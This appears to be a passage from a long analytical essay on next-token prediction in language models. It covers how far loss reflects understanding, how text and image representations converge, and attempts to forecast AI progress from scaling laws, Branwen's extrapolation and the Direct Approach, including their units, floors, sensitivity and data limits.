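The first predictor works out all million hashes in advance. After six digits, it has usually identified the phrase and can predict everything that follows. The second gives each of the 16 possible digits an equal probability, for a loss of 4 bits per digit, and then still has to guess the phrase. The writer didn't need the first predictor's computing power. A computer could easily hash a million phrases, though a language model couldn't do it in the computation it has for one token. If the input were a long random string, no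 computer could hash all the possible inputs.

The same example shows that a program can imitate text well but predict it badly. It could produce convincing lines by picking a phrase, writing its hash and then writing the phrase. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that next-token training would push a model away from this method. Suppose the model gave 99% probability to the first digit of the hash of a phrase it had picked. It would be right only one time in 16, and its expected loss on that digit would be about 9.9 bits. Giving all 16 possible digits equal probability would reduce the loss to 4 bits, so training favours that. When such a model generates a line, it writes random digits followed by an unrelated phrase, and anyone who checked the hash would recognise the line as fake.

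Predicting text can therefore require more than human ability, and people are worse than small language models at guessing the next token. But the difficulty of a task doesn't mean that any system will learn to do it. Another commenter objects that what a loss function rewards is a poor guide to what a system will do. People would gain a lot by predicting winning lottery numbers, for example, but they can't. A model with limited capacity would do better to use it on patterns that are easy to find than on reversing hashes or predicting random slips. The commenter also thinks it's unclear how many of GPT-4's methods of reasoning it discovered itself and how many it copied from reasoning in its training text. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human isn't enough to solve the prediction task.

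A model that predicts text well might still write it badly. One reader of the post defends LeCun's argument about errors in generated text. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it writes at length, it has to continue its own. If it wrongly writes that a chess queen has been captured, it continues as if this were true and may drift further from anything a person would write. Others replied that models can detect and correct mistakes, and one suggested having a model play several games in a row to see whether the later ones were worse. This would test how well the model corrects mistakes rather than what it learned about chess.

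### Do text and images lead to similar representations?

If text and images both reflect the same world, models trained on either might come to represent it similarly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) call this *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. To test it, they gave about 1,000 pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the pictures' captions to language models. They then compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models' representations. For a picture of a harbour, for example, they would find the ten pictures closest to it in the image model and count how many of their captions are also among the ten closest to the harbour's caption in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours in common, which would be 1 for a perfect match and about 0.01 by chance.

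Language models with a lower loss per byte matched the image models better, as the argument about prediction would lead us to expect. But the score reached only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. The researchers leave open whether the low score reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. More detailed captions raised the score, which suggests that some of the mismatch comes from what short captions leave out.

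Their mathematical explanation assumes that a picture and a sentence each capture the underlying event completely. Under that assumption, two learners that tracked which events tend to occur together would find the same pattern. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and sentences don't meet this condition. A photograph of an eclipse can't fully convey what it is like to see one, and a picture can't convey an opinion about free speech.

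Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores can rise just because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the representations' overall shape disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. A set of 1,000 pictures is also a fairly easy test, because a beagle's nearest neighbours might be any other dogs. With a million pictures, the models would have to agree on which beagles look most alike.

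A close enough match would partly answer the octopus argument. If the relations between words matched the relations between things, the octopus might need to see only a few objects to work out which words refer to the rest. A score of 0.16 is far from showing that this would work for individual objects.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Li and colleagues describe heated conversations about world models in which it was unclear what people disagreed about. Their definition requires only that a network represent the state of whatever produced its data. LeCun and Sutton require the network to predict what will happen next, which for LeCun means what will happen after an action. Someone could therefore accept that Othello-GPT represents the board and that Llama-2 represents the locations of cities, and still agree with LeCun that neither result shows a world model.

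The answer also depends on what "understanding" means. For Bender and Koller, meaning connects language to something outside it, so no score on predicting text could show that a system had learned meaning from form alone. Some philosophers hold instead that a word's meaning is largely its role among other words and thoughts, so they could say that an ideal predictor understands most of what it reads. The two sides could agree on every message the octopus would send and still disagree about whether it understood them.

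But they also disagree about what a model trained only on text would get right, which experiments can test. Researchers could describe a stack of household objects in words, ask a base model how likely each object is to fall when someone pulls out the bottom one, and then pull it out. The arrangements would have to be new, so that the model couldn't have read the outcome. Running the same test on a model also trained on video would show how much the video added. If text-only models fell further behind as the arrangements got stranger, even when their loss on ordinary text was very low, that would support LeCun. If they closed the gap as their loss fell, it would be hard to argue that they had learned only what people say.

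## Can the loss and its floor be used to forecast AI progress?

If a low enough loss requires knowledge of people and the world, forecasting the loss might also be a way to forecast what models will be able to do. Scaling laws give the loss for any amount of computing power, and past trends suggest how much computing power developers will have in future years. Deciding which loss corresponds to which ability is the hard part.

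### Branwen's extrapolation

In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen took human prediction as the target. He started from the curve that OpenAI had fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller relatives:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

C is the amount of computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations per second computes in a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a predicted loss of 1.73.

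Branwen then guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, which put the human loss at 0.86. He had little evidence for this. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0, or 1.92 when its prompt included examples. OpenAI had put people's perplexity on this test at 1 to 2 without giving a source.

The curve reaches 0.86 at 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power. Training with that much computing power would have cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. If the computing power of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, developers would reach that level in 2027. Branwen called this extrapolation irresponsible and thought results like this were a good reason to expect the trend to break.

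The trend did slow down. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing more than elevenfold a year, but Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) cites an estimate of only fourfold. At that rate, computing power would be about 6,000 times GPT-3's by Branwen's date, and the curve would give a loss of 1.14. Computing power would reach 2.2 million times GPT-3's around the end of 2030.

The target of 0.86 is more doubtful than the date. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, found that GPT-2's tokens average 4.5 characters on Wikipedia text, and GPT-3 splits text the same way. If the curve's losses are in nats per token, GPT-3's 1.73 is about 0.56 bits per character, which is already better than the 0.7 bits Branwen gave for people elsewhere in the same essay. On the same assumption, the target of 0.86 is 0.28 bits per character, well below the range of 0.38 to 0.48 that Ravanbakhsh and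 colleagues later estimated for the floor of recent web text. The texts differ, but a loss of 0.86 may be impossible with any amount of compute, and Branwen's curve reaches it only because the curve has no floor.

He also mixed units when comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved the loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. But he got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, so it is in bits, while the 1.73 appears to be in nats. In nats, the loss fell from about 2.30 to 1.73, or by 25%.

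The correction strengthens Branwen's argument. He asked what a further fall of about 30% in the loss might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a fall of 50%. By his curve, a thousandfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 28%. That would be slightly larger than the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3, whereas he had expected it to be much smaller.

### How long a judge needs

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a method known as the Direct Approach. It sets a target based on how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. This target doesn't depend on how well people predict text.

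Suppose an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities and starts with even odds. After each token, she multiplies the odds that a person wrote the text by the probability a person would have given that token, divided by the model's probability for it. If a person did write the text, the logarithm of these odds grows by an average of the KL divergence per token, which is the model's reducible loss. If the model wrote it, the odds move the other way at about the same rate, provided the two sets of probabilities are close. The number of tokens she needs is therefore roughly

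$$n \approx \frac{\ln(\text{odds required})}{\text{reducible loss in nats per token}}$$

For odds of 10 to 1, the numerator is 2.30. Reaching those odds would take about 23 tokens for a model with a reducible loss of 0.1 nats per token, and about 230 for one with 0.01. These are averages, since single tokens push the odds up and down and some texts can be identified as a model's much sooner than others.

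No real judge knows the probabilities this well. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply n by a "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human expert needs than the ideal judge. They also assume that a model must be competent at a task if nobody can tell its work from an expert's. For example, if a grandmaster would need to see 250 moves to recognise a chess program, and most games are shorter than that, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster.

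The task they chose for their forecast was writing scientific papers, because they thought AI that automated science would transform the economy. Epoch AI, the research institute where they worked, puts an average paper at about 5,600 tokens. Using Hoffmann's original scaling law, Liu calculates that a training run of C operations can bring the reducible loss down to about 1,070/C^0.154 nats per token. Together these figures give the computing power needed for a model whose papers would pass as human:

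| Slowdown factor | Highest reducible loss allowed | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 nats | 1.5 × 10³⁵ |
| 53 | 0.022 nats | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 290 | 0.119 nats | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The last row is only about twice Liu's figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the first row is more than a billion times the last. All three slowdown factors are plausible by Epoch AI's own estimate. Its researchers polled one another and got a median of 53, with a 70% chance that the factor lies between about 10 and 290.

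Liu tried to estimate the slowdown factor using data from an online game called "Human or Not?", in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's gave a slowdown factor of 5 to 14. But the game used several bots, and Liu had to treat them all as if they had GPT-4's computing power. The players were also members of the public in a hurry, and a trained expert might need less text.

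Using a factor of 10, Liu calculated that a model would need about two billion times GPT-4's computing power to write a convincing 4,000-word paper. That much computing power would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Liu concluded that the first AI with general human-level ability would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

### The forecast and its sensitivity

Epoch AI combined the Direct Approach with projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms to forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The published version gives a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The median date is 2029, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI says these figures aren't its authors' overall view of when such AI will arrive. When he introduced the method, Barnett wrote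 that it would most likely prove useless for this purpose, though he thought the existing alternatives were probably worse.

In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reported a median forecast of 2033 from Epoch AI's model and tested how changing the inputs affected it. The median moved to 2076 if judges were only two to five times slower than ideal, and to 2057 if a model had to pass for human over about ten papers' worth of text instead of one.

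The forecast also depends on the scaling law. In a related version of the model, replacing Hoffmann's constants with the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues moved the median forecast from 2054 to 2044 and lowered the typical computing requirement by a factor of 100. Under the corrected law, the reducible loss falls faster as the amount of training text grows, so a model needs less computing power to get close to the floor.

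Barnett and Besiroglu meant the computing requirement as an upper bound, because passing for human is harder than being useful. A Go program can beat every human player and still make moves that show it isn't human. Developers might also find a way to automate science that takes less computing than imitating scientists' writing. Epoch AI allowed for this by pulling every estimate towards 10²⁵ operations, so that a requirement of 10³² counted as 10³⁰.

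This makes the forecast hard to test. Even if transformative AI came early, the upper bound could still be right. It would be wrong only if a model had enough computing power and still wasn't transformative, and the range in the table is so wide that nobody could say when a model had enough.

### Objections to the method

One reader objected that the fitted floor is only the loss that one kind of network approaches on one collection of text, and may not equal the entropy of language. Barnett agreed that real models might never reach that entropy, partly because their context is limited. But he saw no problem in principle, since a broad enough family of models should approach it.

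In practice, the uncertainty about the floor is large enough to decide the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, 0.334 nats per byte. With a slowdown factor of 53, this is how long its writing would pass for human at different points in their range for the floor:

| Floor, nats per byte | Reducible loss | Ideal judge needs | Human judge needs |
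|---|---|---|---|
| 0.260 (lowest) | 0.074 | 31 bytes | 1,600 bytes |
| 0.317 (best fit) | 0.017 | 135 bytes | 7,200 bytes |
| 0.334 (highest) | 0 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

An average scientific paper is about 25,000 bytes long. The model falls well short of that length with the best-fitting floor, but has already passed it with the highest one. The result depends on the third decimal place of a curve fit, so it can't settle whether a model can do science.

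A second objection is that the scaling law describes average web text, and science is a small part of that. A model could lower its average loss by learning more about celebrity gossip without getting any better at science. Barnett accepted that losses and scaling laws can differ between kinds of text, and said he had used Hoffmann's law because it was the best available. A law fitted to scientific papers would help, but the loss on a paper also depends partly on its wording. Judging papers by their text is also difficult, because one with invented results could read exactly like an honest one, and even an expert judge might have to repeat the experiment to tell them apart. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and tools, but a slowdown factor estimated from how people read wouldn't account for laboratory work.

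The same reader pointed out that people are probably worse at predicting tokens than any GPT model, so a human-level loss can't indicate human-level reasoning. This is a serious problem for Branwen's extrapolation. Barnett replied, correctly, that his method never uses people's predictions. It compares the model's writing with people's writing.

The reader also doubted that matching existing papers would show an ability to make discoveries, because an important paper goes beyond everything before it. Barnett answered that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts, and that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems. Poems are a weak comparison because they can be new without being true. But a perfect predictor of scientific papers would have to give reasonable probabilities to new findings as well as old ones, so the method doesn't reward repetition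 alone.

### Why the floor is not a ceiling

The floor limits how well anyone can guess the exact text, but it doesn't mean that language models must stop improving once their loss can't fall any further, because many tasks have more than one right answer. Suppose you ask for a prime number below 10, and people answer 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often. No predictor can have an expected loss below 2 bits on the answer, yet a model can be right every time by giving any of the four.

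Majumdar draws a similar line between tasks. He defines a "reliability ceiling" as the share of the uncertainty about an output that the input resolves:

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here X is the input, Y is the desired output, H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and I(X;Y) is the information X gives about Y. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, as long as any answer that works counts as correct, including working programs that differ only in their variable names. Missing context lowers the ceiling. Majumdar argues that no added context can raise it to 1 for creative writing, because readers disagree about what is good.

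He also compared published test scores. The best models' scores had levelled off well below full marks on most writing tests, but close to full marks on the mathematics tests where they had levelled off. This fits his account, though scores on a writing test can also level off because its graders are inconsistent. Even for creative writing, his formula limits only how closely a model can match a particular target text, so it doesn't rule out a model that writes a better story than the target.

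Getting better at a task can even raise a model's loss. If a Go program learned to play far better than people, it would give low probabilities to many human moves, so it would predict human games badly. The same could happen with text if a model became much better at a task than the people who wrote the text. Its developers could still ask it to predict a human author, but its loss would then measure how well it predicted the author, not how well it could do the task itself.

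### What each further step costs

Each equal reduction in the loss takes a larger increase in computation than the last. Forethought describes OpenAI's scaling law from 2020, in which the loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much computation. Going from 6 to 5 takes 38 times as much, from 5 to 4 takes 87 times, and from 4 to 3 takes 315 times.

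The floor makes the last reductions in loss require even more computing power. By Liu's formula, GPT-4 had a reducible loss of about 0.14 nats per token. Removing the first quarter of this would take 6.5 times GPT-4's computing power. Removing the second quarter would multiply that requirement by another 14, and removing the third would multiply it by another 90. No finite amount of computing power would remove all of the last quarter.

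Forethought calls this poor but predictable scaling. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Combined with the fourfold annual growth in computing power, this is equivalent to multiplying computing power by about 12 each year, enough to halve the reducible loss in less than two years if the formula held. But algorithmic improvements of this kind don't change the shape of the curve, so the next halving requires multiplying computing power by the same factor again.

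Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on what a model with lower loss can do. Forethought points out that a model's practical value may grow much faster than its loss falls. A coding assistant that makes a mistake in every program might be worth little, while one that makes a mistake in one program in a hundred might be worth a great deal, even though their average losses differ only slightly. So a forecaster who knew next year's loss exactly could still be badly wrong about how useful next year's products will be.

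### Progress after pretraining

Branwen and the Direct Approach both assume that pretraining determines a model's ability. Since 2024, developers have made large gains from methods applied after pretraining. OpenAI's o1 model, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Forethought shows that its accuracy on a competition for elite high-school mathematicians rises with more reinforcement learning and with more computation at the time of answering. Neither method requires a lower pretraining loss, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power.

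This changed how companies spent their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than the one before it. OpenAI had taken a smaller model and trained it more after pretraining. Epoch AI stressed that its exact numbers were uncertain, and expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5.

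*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that each earlier GPT model was about 100 times larger than the last. If GPT-5 had continued this trend, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI because it seemed worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

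A forecaster who looked only at pretraining compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than its predecessor. A company's total compute is no better a guide to its next model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, not for training runs or serving users.

In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. This is consistent with his detective-novel argument, the best-known case for next-word prediction. That argument concerned what a model must learn in order to predict text well, and it didn't imply that pretraining would stay the most efficient way to improve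 models.

There is also evidence that scaling up pretraining still improves models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses the trend in test scores across eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from having ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Meta released the Llama models within eight months in 2024, with sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and trained them by similar methods, so most of the differences between them should come from scale. GPT-4.5 improved by at least the estimated amount. But it came out about two years after GPT-4, so some of its gain may have come from better data and methods, in which case the extra scale contributed less than the comparison suggests. The article explains the smaller models by saying that researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models in other parts of training, which could be true even if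 the returns from pretraining hadn't fallen.

### The supply of text

Epoch AI's forecast doesn't account for how much text exists, though the computing it calls for would require far more text than anyone has. The middle row of the first table above, for example, is 3 × 10³⁰ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this model would train on about 3,000 trillion tokens. LeCun's figure for all public text on the internet is 10¹⁴ bytes, or about 22 trillion tokens at 4.5 bytes each, so the model would need well over 100 times as much.

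In the same interview, Sutskever said the limited supply of data was one reason pretraining can't continue in its old form. Developers can work around the limit by reusing text, buying private collections, adding images and video, or having existing models write new material. Better algorithms may also get more out of each token. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models trained on ordinary text, of which they had more than they needed, so we can't assume it holds for any of these substitutes.

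Substitutes for human text also change what the loss measures. Model-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, so a training set full of it could have a lower floor. A model could then reach a lower loss while learning less about people. To compare such a model with an older one, researchers would have to test both on the same newly written human text.
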